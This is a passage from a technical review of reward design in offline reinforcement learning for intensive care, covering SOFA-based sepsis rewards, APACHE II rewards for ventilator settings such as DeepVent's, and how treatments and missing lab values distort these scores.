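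The level term applies at every step, so its shape affects the total reward for an improvement far more than the change term does. Suppose two patients each improve by two points with fifteen steps left. The one who goes from 7 to 5 gains 0.4 for the change and another 0.38 at each later step, about 6.1 in total. The one who goes from 14 to 12 gains 0.4 for the change and almost nothing afterwards. The improvement near the cutoff therefore earns about fifteen times as much reward, and the only basis for that ratio is the choice of 6 as the cutoff and the steepness of tanh.

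If anything, the Belgian figures suggest that the curve should be steep at higher scores, but the level term is flat from 8 upward. Ferreira and colleagues report mortality of 60% among patients who started between 8 and 11 and did not improve, and over 90% among patients who started above 11.

Huang and colleagues criticised earlier policies for recommending minimal doses to patients with very high SOFA scores, and their own policy gives higher doses as the score rises. To achieve this, they added a separate penalty to the training instead of relying on the reward. The penalty keeps the recommended doses close to those the doctors gave.

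A simple fix would be to stretch the curve by using tanh((SOFA − 6)/4). The level term would then be −0.16 at a SOFA score of 9, −0.23 at 12 and −0.25 at 20. The penalty would still level off, but the program could distinguish moderate from extreme organ failure.

### Penalties that stop at death

If a patient stays at a SOFA score of 12 for another fifteen steps, or two and a half days, the level term lowers the total reward by 15 × 0.25 = 3.75, or by 3.5 with the study's discount factor of 0.99. If the patient dies early, the agent avoids this penalty, as it would with any level term.

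The reward penalizes death only through the rise in SOFA that comes before it. From 12, the score can rise by at most 12 points, a penalty of 2.4. Dying now therefore earns a higher total reward than surviving two and a half more days at a score of 12. Recovery earns more than either. A patient who improves by one point per step from 12 to 4 and then stays at 4 collects about +2 over the same fifteen steps. The reward therefore undervalues treatments that keep patients alive through a long period of severe organ failure, when recovery may come only after the record ends.

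A terminal reward would correct this, as it does in Wang and colleagues' 2022 formula. Huang and colleagues' reward equation has no such term, and neither does their appendix, which lists the discount factor, learning rates and network sizes. The longest run of penalties after the first step totals 20 × 0.25 = 5, so rewards of +3 for survival and −3 for death would have outweighed it. Fang and colleagues reward survival in a second task, on ventilator settings, but their sepsis task has no terminal reward either.

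Researchers who run sepsis trials have a similar problem. Lambden and colleagues point out that patients who die have no later SOFA scores, so the treatment group with more deaths can end up with the better average. They describe three remedies:

- carry the last score forward
- assign the maximum score
- add a separate penalty for death

In a reward like this one, carrying a score of 12 forward for fifteen steps after death would raise the penalty for dying to 3.75, the same as for surviving at 12. Assigning the maximum score of 24 instead would add 2.4 for the rise in score but almost nothing for its level, because the level penalty is nearly the same at 24 as at 12. Only a separate penalty for death lets researchers choose how much worse than survival it should be.

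Below the cutoff, longer records accumulate more reward. A patient with a SOFA score of 3 receives about 0.25 at every step, so one who is well enough to leave after five steps ends with a total of 1.2, while one who stays for all 21 ends with 5.2. The formula has no term that offsets this difference.

Both effects depend on where the level term crosses zero. Because records end at different times, adding a constant to every step's reward can change which policy is best. By choosing 6, the researchers therefore set both where the curve is steep and for which patients a longer record increases the total reward. Mortality figures could justify making the curve steep near 6, but they don't justify rewarding a longer record for a patient at 5 and penalizing it for a patient at 7.

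It is unclear whether this affected the recommended doses. When Huang and colleagues estimated the value of several policies, giving no fluid or vasopressor scored slightly higher than both the doctors' treatment and the trained policy. They think the network overestimates the value of treatments that are rare in the records, a pattern an earlier study had also found. A reward with no penalty for death could also raise the estimate for giving neither treatment, and the experiment cannot separate the two causes.

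### Cut points inside the score

SOFA's own thresholds make the cutoff's effect more erratic. If a patient with a total of 6 goes from a platelet count of 102 to 99 (in thousands per μl), the total becomes 7. The penalty is 0.2 for the change and 0.19 at each later step, or about 3.1 over fifteen steps. A fall from 149 to 102 carries no penalty. Treatment can also move a patient past the cutoff, since starting a vasopressor can raise the total from 4 to 7 at once.

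*TECM* replaces the steps with curves and calls the result cxSOFA, a continuous extension of SOFA. For the lungs, the score is 4 minus one hundredth of the PaO₂/FiO₂ ratio, with a minimum of 0, so a ratio of 250 scores 1.5 instead of 2. For platelets, the researchers fitted a polynomial:

| Platelets (thousands per μl) | SOFA | cxSOFA |
|---|---|---|
| 149 | 1 | 0 |
| 102 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 99 | 2 | 0.99 |

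The large fall from 149 to 102 now counts for almost a point, and the small one from 102 to 99 for 0.05.

For both of these organs, cxSOFA can be as much as one point lower than SOFA for the same patient, so a cutoff of 6 on one score can't be applied to the other. The study avoids the problem by leaving out the level term. Its reward at each step is the fall in cxSOFA, except at the step before a death, where the reward is −15.

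A polynomial that fits well at the thresholds can be badly wrong between them. Unless the paper misprints the coefficients, this happened to the bilirubin curve. At 65 μmol/l (3.8 mg/dl), where SOFA gives 2 points, the formula gives more than 3. At 150 μmol/l (8.8 mg/dl), where SOFA gives 3 points, it gives a negative number. If a patient's bilirubin rose from the first value to the second, the agent would earn a large reward even though the patient's liver had got worse. Straight lines between the thresholds would have been safer.

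The researchers trained four algorithms on both versions of the score. They looked at patients whose heparin treatment matched the policy's recommendations in more than 70% of the time windows. With conservative Q-learning, a method designed for fixed records, mortality in this group was 1.17% for the SOFA policy and 0.74% for the cxSOFA policy, compared with 1.83% under the doctors' actual treatment. Mortality was also lower with cxSOFA for the other three algorithms, although for one of them the hospital stay rose from 8.0 to 9.9 days.

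These differences are weak evidence in favor of a smoother reward. Patients whose doctors agreed with a policy may have been less ill to begin with. The networks trained on the cxSOFA reward also received the six cxSOFA components as their description of the patient, while the others received the six SOFA components. The more detailed description, rather than the reward, could account for the whole improvement.

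*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) smooths the score differently, for simulated sepsis patients based on MIMIC-III. It replaces each threshold with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 as the measurement passes the threshold. A measurement exactly at the threshold counts for half of the step. The smoothed total therefore stays closer to the original than cxSOFA does, and the curve cannot swing up and down between thresholds.

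They also changed what goes into the score. For the lungs, they used oxygen saturation instead of PaO₂/FiO₂, with cut points at 94, 90, 85 and 80%. They left out platelets because too many values were missing, which can lower a patient's total by up to 4 points. A 6 on this scale can therefore mean more organ failure than a 6 on the original one.

Wang, Kawano and colleagues use a reward that needs no cutoff. It is the negative of the smoothed SOFA score, minus a penalty for the vasopressor dose, added up over continuous time, so the score penalty for an hour at 12 is twice that for an hour at 6. They add up the reward over a fixed period for every simulated patient, so death does not end the penalties early.

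Smoothing the reward cannot make up for rare measurements. In the same data, recorded bilirubin is almost constant during many stays because laboratories measure it infrequently and the researchers fill the gaps with the last known value, so the liver part of the reward hardly changes.

### Choosing a cutoff from data

Researchers who want a cutoff can look for one in the records they train on, but they need to use the score exactly as the program will receive it. Huang and colleagues average repeated measurements within four hours, while the standard procedure takes the worst value in 24 hours. The same patient will tend to score lower in their data than in the Belgian study, so a threshold from one would not fit the other, even if it were well founded.

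The next step is to plot mortality against the score. *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* provides a model for this, because it used two methods to set cut points for each organ. Generalized additive models draw a smooth curve of mortality against a measurement without assuming the curve's shape. Classification and regression trees search for the values that best separate patients who died from those who survived. The researchers tested the trees with ten-fold cross-validation, fitting them on nine tenths of the data, checking them on the remaining tenth and repeating this for each tenth. A panel of experts then reviewed the results and could overrule them.

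Both methods would work for the total score. If mortality rises steeply within a narrow range of scores, the tanh should be centered on that range and scaled to its width. If mortality instead rises steadily from low scores to high ones, there is no cutoff, and a fixed penalty per point would fit better. A tree will usually return a split even then, so researchers need the mortality curve to judge whether the split marks a real cutoff.

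The effect of a cutoff at 6 will depend on the patients. Mortality in intensive care ranged from 4.5% to 20.5% across the ten groups in the SOFA-2 study. *Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score as a Predictor of Intensive Care Unit Mortality* followed 130 patients with facial injuries. The 105 survivors had an average SOFA score of 6.5 on admission, so a typical survivor would have started with a penalty. The 25 patients who died had an average of 11.0, and a cutoff midway between the two averages would be close to 9. The sample is too small to set a cutoff for other hospitals, but it shows that the score dividing survivors from patients who died can be well above 6.

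The same total can also come from different organs. *Analyzing how the components of the SOFA score change over time* used logistic regression to estimate how strongly each organ's score on the first and seventh days is linked to death, in MIMIC-IV and in a database of 208 hospitals. A similar analysis of the training data would show whether 6 points from the lungs and kidneys carry the same risk as 6 points from the liver and platelets, and whether this changes during the stay. If the risks differ widely, no single cutoff on the total will suit all patients.

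Researchers can train the same program with cutoffs of 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12, and once without a level term, and compare the doses it recommends. If the doses hardly change, the choice of 6 makes little difference. Otherwise, clinicians should decide which doses make sense. Researchers can't use the expected total reward to choose between cutoffs, because it depends on the cutoff as well as the weights. They need a measure that doesn't include the cutoff, such as estimated survival or the measure Fang and colleagues use, which counts survivors among the patients whose doctors' doses were closest to the policy's. Huang and colleagues report results only for a cutoff of 6.

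### An old cutoff on the revised score

SOFA-2 changes what a score of 6 means. For two organs, the cut points compare as follows:

| Measurement and version | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaO₂/FiO₂ (mmHg), original SOFA | 400 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| PaO₂/FiO₂ (mmHg), SOFA-2 | 300 | 225 | 150 | 75 |
| Bilirubin (mg/dl), original SOFA | 1.2 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Bilirubin (mg/dl), SOFA-2 | 1.2 | 3 | 6 | 12 |

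A patient with a PaO₂/FiO₂ of 250 and bilirubin of 2.5 gets 4 points for the lungs and liver under the original score and 2 under SOFA-2. If the other organs contribute 3 points in both versions, the total falls from 7 to 5. The reward's level term then changes from −0.19 to +0.19, so over 21 windows the total reward would be about 8 higher, although the patient is no healthier.

Lowering the cutoff by two points would not solve this, because other patients' totals change by different amounts. Someone with a PaO₂/FiO₂ of 280 and normal bilirubin loses one point from these two organs, while someone with a ratio of 210 and the same bilirubin loses none. The revision also changes cut points for other organs and counts drugs and devices that the 1996 score does not cover. Its developers compared individual patients' old and new totals in eICU, a public database, and a table of such comparisons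 would show which SOFA-2 scores patients with an old score of 6 receive. But the converted cutoff would be as weakly justified as the original, so it makes more sense to plot the mortality curve again using SOFA-2.

The SOFA-2 total is only slightly better than the original at separating patients who die from those who survive. In a random pair of one patient who died and one who survived, the patient who died has the higher first-day score about 79% of the time with SOFA-2 and 77% with the original, counting ties as half. A hospital that switches to SOFA-2 would gain little accuracy from the total but would have to retrain any policy that takes the original score as an input.

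## APACHE II as a reward for ventilator settings

APACHE II rewards are less common than SOFA rewards. *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kondrup, Jiralerspong et al., 2023) introduced one for DeepVent, a program that recommends ventilator settings. The paper presented it as usable in many areas of healthcare without much specialist knowledge. Later ventilation studies have copied, corrected or dropped it.

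### Three settings every four hours

DeepVent chooses three settings:

- tidal volume, the amount of air in each breath, in ml per kg of ideal body weight
- positive end-expiratory pressure (PEEP), the pressure that the ventilator keeps in the lungs at the end of a breath
- FiO₂, the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes

Kondrup and colleagues divided each of the three ventilator settings into seven ranges, which gives 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 possible actions. They took patients from MIMIC-III and split the first 72 hours of ventilation into four-hour windows, so a full record contains 18 decisions. The state consists of 36 variables, including the SOFA score and all the measurements that the reward depends on, but not the APACHE II score itself.

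They trained the program with conservative Q-learning, which lowers the Q-values of all actions and raises those of the actions the doctors took. This keeps the program's choices close to the doctors' own.

The terminal reward is +1 if the patient is still alive after 90 days and −1 otherwise. At every earlier step the reward is

r = (A′ − A) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

Here A is a modified APACHE II score in the current window and A′ is the same score in the next one. As printed, the formula gives a positive reward when the score rises, that is, when the patient gets worse. Kondrup and colleagues intended the opposite, since they describe the reward as encouraging improvement, so the calculations below use the opposite sign.

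### Nine of the twelve measurements

Kondrup and colleagues removed three of APACHE II's twelve physiological measurements. They left out FiO₂ and respiratory rate because the program might have earned rewards for keeping them in the normal range. A patient who is short of oxygen can benefit greatly from a high FiO₂ for a while, and the reward should not discourage that. They left out hematocrit because too many values were missing, although the state still included hemoglobin, which closely tracks it. They also left out the points for age and chronic illness, which makes no difference to a reward based on changes in the score.

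The remaining nine variables are temperature, mean arterial pressure, heart rate, arterial pH, sodium, potassium, creatinine, white blood cells and the Glasgow Coma Scale. Their combined score ranges from 0 to 44, or from 0 to 48 in acute renal failure. With a range of 44, one point is worth 1/44, or about 0.023.

Removing FiO₂ also removed the whole oxygenation item, because APACHE II uses FiO₂ only to decide which of two oxygen measurements counts. The score therefore no longer measures how well the lungs supply the blood with oxygen, which is a strange gap in a reward for setting a ventilator. If a patient's blood oxygen falls, the intermediate reward stays the same until the heart rate, pH or another item changes. The program does receive oxygen saturation as part of the state, so it can learn that low saturation tends to come before a worse score or death.

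Kondrup and colleagues defend the shortened score by arguing that each item contributes independently to the total, so the remaining items still show how ill a patient is. The items are added independently, but the evidence that APACHE II predicts death comes from the full score, based on the worst values in the first 24 hours. They do not report whether their nine-item score, or its change over four hours, is associated with 90-day mortality, although they could have checked this in the same records.

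Removing parts of the score also changes the relative weight of the rest. The coma scale accounts for 12 of 71 points in the original and 12 of 44 in the modified version, so its share rises from 17% to 27%. Doctors often sedate ventilated patients, which affects their coma score, and DeepVent does not control sedation.

Four-hour windows also make the score more erratic. Under APACHE II's cut points, a rise in heart rate from 109 to 110 beats per minute adds 2 points, a penalty of 0.045. In the original score, a brief rise counts once, as the day's worst value, but DeepVent's reward penalizes the rise in one window and rewards the fall in the next.

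### A point now or survival in three days

Kondrup and colleagues trained DeepVent with a discount factor of 0.75. They tried five values from 0.25 to 0.99 and call 0.75 optimal, but they do not say what they compared. This is unusually low for a program whose main objective, they say, is to keep patients alive in the long term. At the first of 18 decisions, survival is worth 0.75¹⁷, or about 0.0075, while one point of the score is worth three times as much.

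The table converts the reward for survival into points of the modified score, assuming that the point is gained in the next window.

| Time since the start of ventilation | Reward for survival, discount factor 0.75 | Equivalent in score points | Equivalent with a discount factor of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 0.0075 | 0.3 | 37 |
| 24 hours | 0.042 | 1.9 | 39 |
| 48 hours | 0.24 | 10 | 42 |

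No ventilator setting turns certain death into certain survival, so settings differ less in their effect on survival than these figures suggest. Suppose one setting at the first decision raises a patient's chance of survival by 5 percentage points. The rewards for survival and death differ by 2 points, so the setting gains 0.05 × 2 × 0.0075 = 0.00075 in reward. Another setting could gain as much by lowering the score by an average of one thirtieth of a point.

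The low discount factor also favors temporary improvements. If the score falls by one point in the first window and rises again in the second, the program keeps a quarter of the reward, or 0.006, which is three quarters of the value of survival at the same moment. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would keep only a hundredth of the reward.

With a short horizon, errors in the Q-values spread less from step to step, and the effect of a ventilator setting on blood pressure over the next few hours is easier to detect than its effect on survival three months later. But it also means that on the first day, DeepVent is trained mostly to improve nine measurements over the following half day or so. The same formula with another discount factor gives a very different objective. Fang and colleagues used the same reward for ventilation with a discount factor of 0.99, which makes survival worth over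 a hundred times as many points at the first decision as in DeepVent.

### How much the score added

To find out whether the score helped, Kondrup and colleagues trained a second version with the terminal reward alone. They then used a network to estimate, from the records, how much reward each policy would collect. They counted only the terminal reward, which makes the comparison fairer than if they had also counted the score.

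Kondrup and colleagues do not state the discount factor for the evaluation, but it cannot have been 0.75 if the records run for the full 72 hours. With that factor, the average value at the first decision would have been 0.0075 even if every patient had survived, but the value for the doctors' own treatment is 0.502. They also give 1 as the highest possible value, so the discount factor must have been equal or close to 1. Without a discount, 0.502 would mean that 75% of the patients survived.

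An earlier short paper by the same group, *Deep Conservative Reinforcement Learning for Personalization of Mechanical Ventilation Treatment*, reports the same comparison for 19,780 ventilated patients but describes its version of the score less clearly.

| Policy | Earlier short paper | 2023 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 0.502 | 0.502 |
| Network trained to imitate the doctors | not reported | 0.572 |
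| DeepVent without the score | 0.762 | 0.729 |
| DeepVent with the score | 0.797 | 0.743 |
| Difference made by the score | 0.035 | 0.014 |

In the 2023 paper, the score accounts for 0.014 of a total gain of 0.241 over the doctors, or about 6%. Without a discount, this corresponds to a rise in estimated survival from 86.5% to 87.2%. The difference is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is probably more than random variation between training runs. But the standard errors do not cover mistakes in the evaluation method, and there are signs that those mistakes are larger than 0.014.

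The network that imitates the doctors has an estimated value 0.070 higher than the doctors themselves. A gain that large from copying is suspicious, although imitation might smooth out some bad decisions. Kondrup and colleagues calculated the doctors' value from what happened to the patients but used the evaluation network to estimate the other values, so that network's estimates may be too high. The estimated gain from DeepVent is also hard to believe, because it would mean cutting 90-day deaths roughly in half, from 25% to 13%, by changing three settings during the first three days.

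The estimate for DeepVent without the score fell by 0.033 between the two papers, more than twice the 0.014 difference that adding the score made in the later paper. Removing respiratory rate from the state might explain the fall. The revision of the score cannot, because this version of DeepVent never used the score. If a change to the state can move the estimate by 0.033, a difference of 0.014 is weak evidence that the score improves survival.

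DeepVent's recommendations look safe, but the score probably contributed little to this. The program mostly recommended tidal volumes of 5 to 7.5 ml/kg, within the usual optimal range of 4 to 8. A comparison program without the conservative training method often recommended more than 15 ml/kg, which doctors rarely use and which is associated with lung injury and death. Kondrup and colleagues do not say whether they trained this program with the score. If they did, the score did not prevent dangerous settings. In any case, none of its nine items measures lung injury.

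### The reversed sign

As printed, the formula has a sign that makes the score reward positive when the patient deteriorates. With a discount factor of 0.75, a program trained on this formula would receive three times as much reward at the first decision for a one-point deterioration as for the patient's survival. The sign is the same in the preprint and in the version that Kondrup and colleagues published at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence.

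The formula as printed rewards making patients worse, which is probably a misprint. The surrounding text describes a reward for improvement, and the formula also differs from the text by defining survival as being alive at the current step, while the text refers to 90 days. DeepVent's estimated survival was slightly higher than that of a program trained without the score, which also suggests a misprint, since rewarding worse health should have lowered it. This evidence is weak because the difference is small and the conservative training method would have kept even a badly rewarded program close to the doctors' choices.

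The papers alone don't establish which sign Kondrup and colleagues used in the reward, but their code is public, and the line that calculates the reward would show it.

An error can spread even if it exists only in print. In 2024, Fang and colleagues reprinted the formula with the same sign and explained only that the agent receives rewards for increases or decreases in the score. A researcher who programs the reward from either paper without noticing the sign will train a policy to raise APACHE II scores.

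### Rewards in later ventilation studies

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning*, kept the APACHE II score and corrected the sign by subtracting the next score from the current one. They added a similar term for driving pressure, the difference between the peak pressure during a breath and PEEP, because high driving pressure may mean the ventilator is injuring the lungs. They divided each change by the highest value in their data and gave both terms a weight of 0.5. The terminal reward is still +1 if the patient survives 90 days and −1 if not. Their data cover 11,585 patients in two-hour windows, and their program chooses five ventilator settings.

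With this reward, the program can again earn points directly through the settings it chooses, which Kondrup and colleagues had tried to prevent. Two of the five settings, inspiratory pressure and PEEP, largely determine the driving pressure, so the program can earn a reward immediately by lowering that pressure. Gentler ventilation is desirable, but too little pressure leaves too much carbon dioxide in the blood. Respiratory rate is another of the five settings, and Yu and colleagues do not mention removing it from APACHE II. If they used the whole score, the program can also earn points by choosing a normal rate.

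Yu and colleagues also tested policies on 98 digital twins, which are computer models of the heart and lungs based on data from patients in Aachen. They checked how often blood oxygen, carbon dioxide and peak pressure all stayed within safe limits.

| Policy | Value estimated from records | Safety limits met in digital twins |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.46 | 43.9% |
| DeepVent | 0.79 | 34.7% |
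| Yu and colleagues' program | 0.87 | 48.0% |

DeepVent did much better than the clinicians on the records but worse than them in the simulation, which is the kind of test Kondrup and colleagues had themselves suggested as more reliable. The percentages correspond to 43 of the 98 simulated patients for the clinicians, 34 for DeepVent and 47 for Yu and colleagues' program, so that program's lead over the clinicians is only four patients. The test also can't show whether the APACHE II reward caused DeepVent's result, because Yu and colleagues do not say which reward they used to train their copy of DeepVent and report no version of their own program without the score.

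*IntelliLung* (Yousuf, Li and colleagues, 2025) dropped APACHE II. Yousuf, Li and colleagues argue that intermediate and terminal rewards are hard to combine because either can dominate at different points of the stay, depending on the size of the terminal reward. DeepVent's discount arithmetic is a clear example. They also consider mortality a poor measure of ventilation, since it also depends on the underlying disease and other illnesses.

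The reward used by Yousuf and colleagues has three parts. The program receives up to 1 point per step for keeping seven measurements within safe ranges, with half of the weight on measurements of blood oxygen. It also loses 1 point at every step, so it cannot gain by prolonging ventilation to collect points for safe values. The last part is based on ventilator-free days, usually the number of days out of the first 28 or 30 that a patient spends off the ventilator. If a patient dies after coming off it, only the days between then and death count. Yousuf and colleagues add this part at every step instead of only at the end, so the outcome's effect on early decisions is no longer discounted 17 times.

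This reward can still penalize death too lightly. With a 28-day limit, a patient who survives after 28 days on the ventilator has no ventilator-free days, the same as a patient who dies on it in the first week. The survivor is also penalized at many more steps. The published version, *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL with Hybrid Actions* (2026), selects the reward with multi-objective optimization, a search for good compromises between competing goals.

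Other studies reward oxygen more directly. *Methodology for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) rewards increases in blood oxygen and discourages aggressive tidal volumes and FiO₂ settings. For ventilation, Xu and colleagues reward an oxygen saturation of 94 to 98% and a mean blood pressure of 70 to 80 mmHg, and subtract half as much for values outside those ranges. They keep a terminal reward for survival.

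These rewards fill the gap that DeepVent left, but researchers disagree about the right ranges. Yousuf and colleagues set the safe range for oxygen saturation at 88 to 96% and for mean blood pressure at 60 to 109 mmHg. Under their reward, a patient with a saturation of 90% and a mean blood pressure of 90 mmHg would earn the maximum reward for both, while the reward used by Xu and colleagues would penalize both.

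## Treatments and missing measurements that change the score

DeepVent removed FiO₂ from APACHE II so that its program could not earn rewards simply by choosing a normal setting. The sepsis rewards described so far leave a similar flaw in SOFA uncorrected. SOFA scores the circulation partly by vasopressor dose, which is one of the two things a sepsis program usually controls. The program's action can therefore change its reward before the patient's condition has changed.

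### A penalty for starting norepinephrine

Suppose a patient with sepsis has a mean arterial pressure of 65 mmHg and receives no vasopressor. Circulation scores 1 point and the other organs add 4, for a SOFA total of 5. The doctors start norepinephrine at 0.05 μg/kg/min, and the pressure rises to 75. Under the original SOFA table, any norepinephrine dose up to 0.1 scores 3 points, so the total rises to 7 even though the patient's blood pressure has improved. According to *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score*, one hour of norepinephrine at well below 0.1 is enough to score the 3 points.

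The table shows the reward for this step under three formulas, assuming that lactate and the other organs stay the same.

| Reward | No drug, SOFA stays at 5 | Norepinephrine, SOFA rises to 7 | Extra cost of each later step at 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raghu and colleagues, 2017 | −0.025 | −0.25 | none |
| Wang and colleagues, 2022 | −0.5 | −2.5 | 0.2 |
| Huang and colleagues, 2022 (cutoff at 6) | +0.19 | −0.21 | 0.38 |

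Under Raghu and colleagues' weights, norepinephrine would offset its penalty if it raised the chance of survival by 0.75 percentage points, because survival and death are 30 points apart. Lowering lactate by just over 0.1 mmol/l would also offset it. Under Wang and colleagues' weights, the drug would have to raise the chance of survival by 4 percentage points to offset the first step's penalty alone. Huang and colleagues' reward includes neither survival nor lactate, so the drug can offset its penalty only by lowering the scores for other organs. If the patient needs norepinephrine for a day, the level term alone subtracts 6 × 0.38, or about 2.3, from the reward.

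Fluids can also raise blood pressure, but SOFA does not count them. If the same patient's pressure had reached 75 after an infusion of fluid, the total would have fallen from 5 to 4. Huang and colleagues' reward for that step would be +0.39, compared with −0.21 when norepinephrine produced the same improvement. Compared with the doctors, their trained policy gives more fluid, almost always recommends at least some, and recommends large vasopressor doses less often. The reward could explain this preference, but so could errors in the estimated Q-values. A bias towards fluids could be harmful, because excess fluid can collect in the tissues and damage organs later.

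The penalty applies mainly to starting norepinephrine. Any dose above 0.1 μg/kg/min scores the maximum of 4 points, so raising it further doesn't change the score. When Huang and colleagues applied the usual five dose levels to their data, the second-highest level covered doses from 0.20 to 0.45 and the highest covered everything above 0.45. Both levels score 4 points, so the circulation part of the reward is the same at 0.25 as at 2.5. Gottesman and colleagues' 2019 guidelines warn that a program rewarded only for reaching blood pressure targets might give excessive doses of vasopressors. Although SOFA discourages the first small dose, it does nothing to discourage excessive ones.

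Stopping the drug earns back the penalty from the change term. If the patient's pressure then stays above 70, the total falls from 7 to 4, which earns 0.375 under Raghu and colleagues' weights. If the doctors stop too early and the pressure drops to 65 again, the total falls from 7 to 5, which earns 0.25. Stopping too early earns two thirds of the reward for stopping at the right time, at least until the low pressure damages other organs.

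Replacing one drug with another can affect the score in the same way as stopping the drug. Angiotensin II raises blood pressure, but the original SOFA table does not list it. ATHOS-3, a trial of this drug in patients with severe low blood pressure, used the change in circulation score as a key secondary outcome. *Sensitivity to angiotensin II dose in patients with vasodilatory shock* reports that, among 79 patients who needed only a low dose, 52% had stopped all other vasopressors after 48 hours, and the circulation score had fallen by an average of 2.2 points. Among 84 patients on higher doses, the figures were 30% and 1.33 points. Lambden and colleagues point out that the trial did not convert angiotensin II into an equivalent dose of norepinephrine, so part of the improvement may only reflect dependence on a different drug. They recommend such conversions for vasopressin too, counting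 0.04 units per minute as 0.1 μg/kg/min of norepinephrine.

The vasopressor thresholds also reflect older practice. *External validation of a modified cardiovascular sequential organ failure assessment score* notes that SOFA dates from a time when doctors preferred dopamine and used vasopressors more sparingly. Doctors now give norepinephrine earlier and more freely, so a patient who scores 3 points for circulation today is probably less ill than one who scored 3 in 1996.

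SOFA-2 still scores drug doses. Under the version described in *Prognostic discrimination of SOFA-2 vs. SOFA-1 and incremental information from cardiovascular scoring*, only infusions of at least an hour count, and dopamine alone scores 2 points up to 20 μg/kg/min. A dopamine dose of 10 μg/kg/min therefore scores 2 points instead of the 3 it scored under the original SOFA. *Modified cardiovascular SOFA score in sepsis* tested versions that combine low blood pressure and drug dose with lactate, which adds another measurement of the patient.

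Some newer studies strengthen the link between dose and reward. In *MedGym*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues acknowledge that their score depends on the treatment as well as the patient. They score the circulation by vasopressor dose alone, and blood pressure isn't among the six measurements for their simulated sepsis patients. An untreated patient in deep shock therefore has the lowest possible circulation score. Their reward also subtracts a second penalty for the dose, to discourage unnecessarily aggressive treatment. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) does the same.

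In the physiological equations behind *MedGym*, a vasopressor raises lactate, lowers urine output, and improves none of the six measurements, so nothing offsets these penalties. A neural network corrects the equations using each patient's record, so the complete simulator may contain some benefit. But clinicians give the drug mainly to raise blood pressure, and the simulator has no variable for blood pressure.

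### Ventilators, sedatives, dialysis and transfusions

Other treatments change other parts of the score. The last column of the table compares the direction of each change with the condition of the organ that part of the score is supposed to measure.

| Treatment | Example | Points for the organ | How the score moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluids | Mean arterial pressure rises from 65 to 75 mmHg | 1 → 0 | With the patient's condition |
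| Norepinephrine, 0.05 μg/kg/min | Mean arterial pressure rises from 65 to 75 mmHg | 1 → 3 | Against it |
| Starting a ventilator | PaO₂/FiO₂ is 150 before and just after | 2 → 3 | Without any change in the lungs |
| Sedation | Glasgow Coma Scale falls from 14 to 7 | 1 → 3 | Without any change in the brain |
| Dialysis | Creatinine falls from 5.5 to 1.8 mg/dl | 4 → 1 | Without any change in the kidneys |
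| Platelet transfusion | Platelets rise from 18,000 to 55,000 per μl | 4 → 2 | With the count, but not with its cause |

A patient can score 3 or 4 points for the lungs only while receiving respiratory support. Someone with a PaO₂/FiO₂ of 90 scores 2 points without a ventilator and 4 with one, so starting ventilation carries the largest penalty for patients with the worst lung function. Once a patient is on the ventilator, the score is more informative. If a better pressure setting raises the ratio from 150 to 220, the score falls from 3 to 2 because the lungs are passing more oxygen into the blood.

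Raising FiO₂ can worsen the SOFA lung score even when it increases the oxygen in the blood, because the score uses arterial oxygen pressure divided by FiO₂. Suppose a ventilated patient has an oxygen pressure of 80 mmHg at an FiO₂ of 0.4, a ratio of 200. If doctors raise FiO₂ to 0.6 and the pressure reaches only 90, the ratio falls to 150 and the score rises by a point. *MedGym* instead scores the lungs by oxygen saturation and lets the program control FiO₂, so the program can improve the score by supplying more oxygen even if the lungs are no better.

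Sedation makes the coma scale hard to interpret, and studies handle it differently. SOFA's developers used an assumed value for sedated patients. Lambden and colleagues recommend keeping the last value from before intubation, or 15 if nobody recorded one. They recommend testing again only when the sedative infusion has been off for 24 hours and the bedside clinician is satisfied that the drug has worn off. This rule removes the artificial rise from 1 to 3, but it also hides real changes, such as the effects of a stroke during sedation.

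Dialysis removes creatinine from the blood, so the kidneys appear to recover. Counting urine output would correct this for a patient who passes less than 200 ml a day, since the higher of the creatinine and urine scores applies. Lambden and colleagues suggest considering a fixed 4 points for anyone on dialysis. That prevents the false recovery but penalizes starting dialysis early, because a patient with a creatinine of 3.0 would go from 2 points to 4 on the day dialysis began. For platelets, they recommend using the lowest count before a transfusion.

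Most sepsis programs control none of these four treatments, but they still receive the resulting rewards. For example, a patient might have a PaO₂/FiO₂ of 150, a Glasgow score of 14 and a mean arterial pressure of 65. Within four hours, doctors put the patient on a ventilator, give sedation and start norepinephrine. The lung score rises from 2 to 3, the nervous system score from 1 to 3 and the circulation score from 1 to 3. SOFA has risen by 5 points although no organ has got worse, which gives a penalty of 0.625 under Raghu and colleagues' weights. The program's data include only fluids and the vasopressor as actions, so it attributes the whole penalty to them.

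The same applies to the heparin study, *TECM*. If doctors start norepinephrine in a window in which the patient also receives heparin, the rise in the score counts against the heparin. With enough patients, random coincidences would average out, but those that occur because doctors start several treatments together for a deteriorating patient would not.

### Late and missing measurements

*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) uses SOFA instead of mortality as its reward, on the grounds that SOFA gives an instantaneous assessment of six organ systems. In hospital records, only part of the score is instantaneous. Bilirubin, platelets and creatinine come from blood tests, and even for clinical trials, Lambden and colleagues ask only for daily laboratory values, if possible. With four-hour windows, a daily test provides a new value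 in only one window out of six.

If software fills the gaps between tests with the last known value, the liver and clotting scores cannot change until the next test, and the kidney score can change only through urine output. Most of the change in SOFA from one window to the next then comes from the lung, nervous system and circulation scores, which ventilators, sedatives and vasopressors change directly. Infrequent testing therefore increases the share of the reward that reflects treatment rather than recovery.

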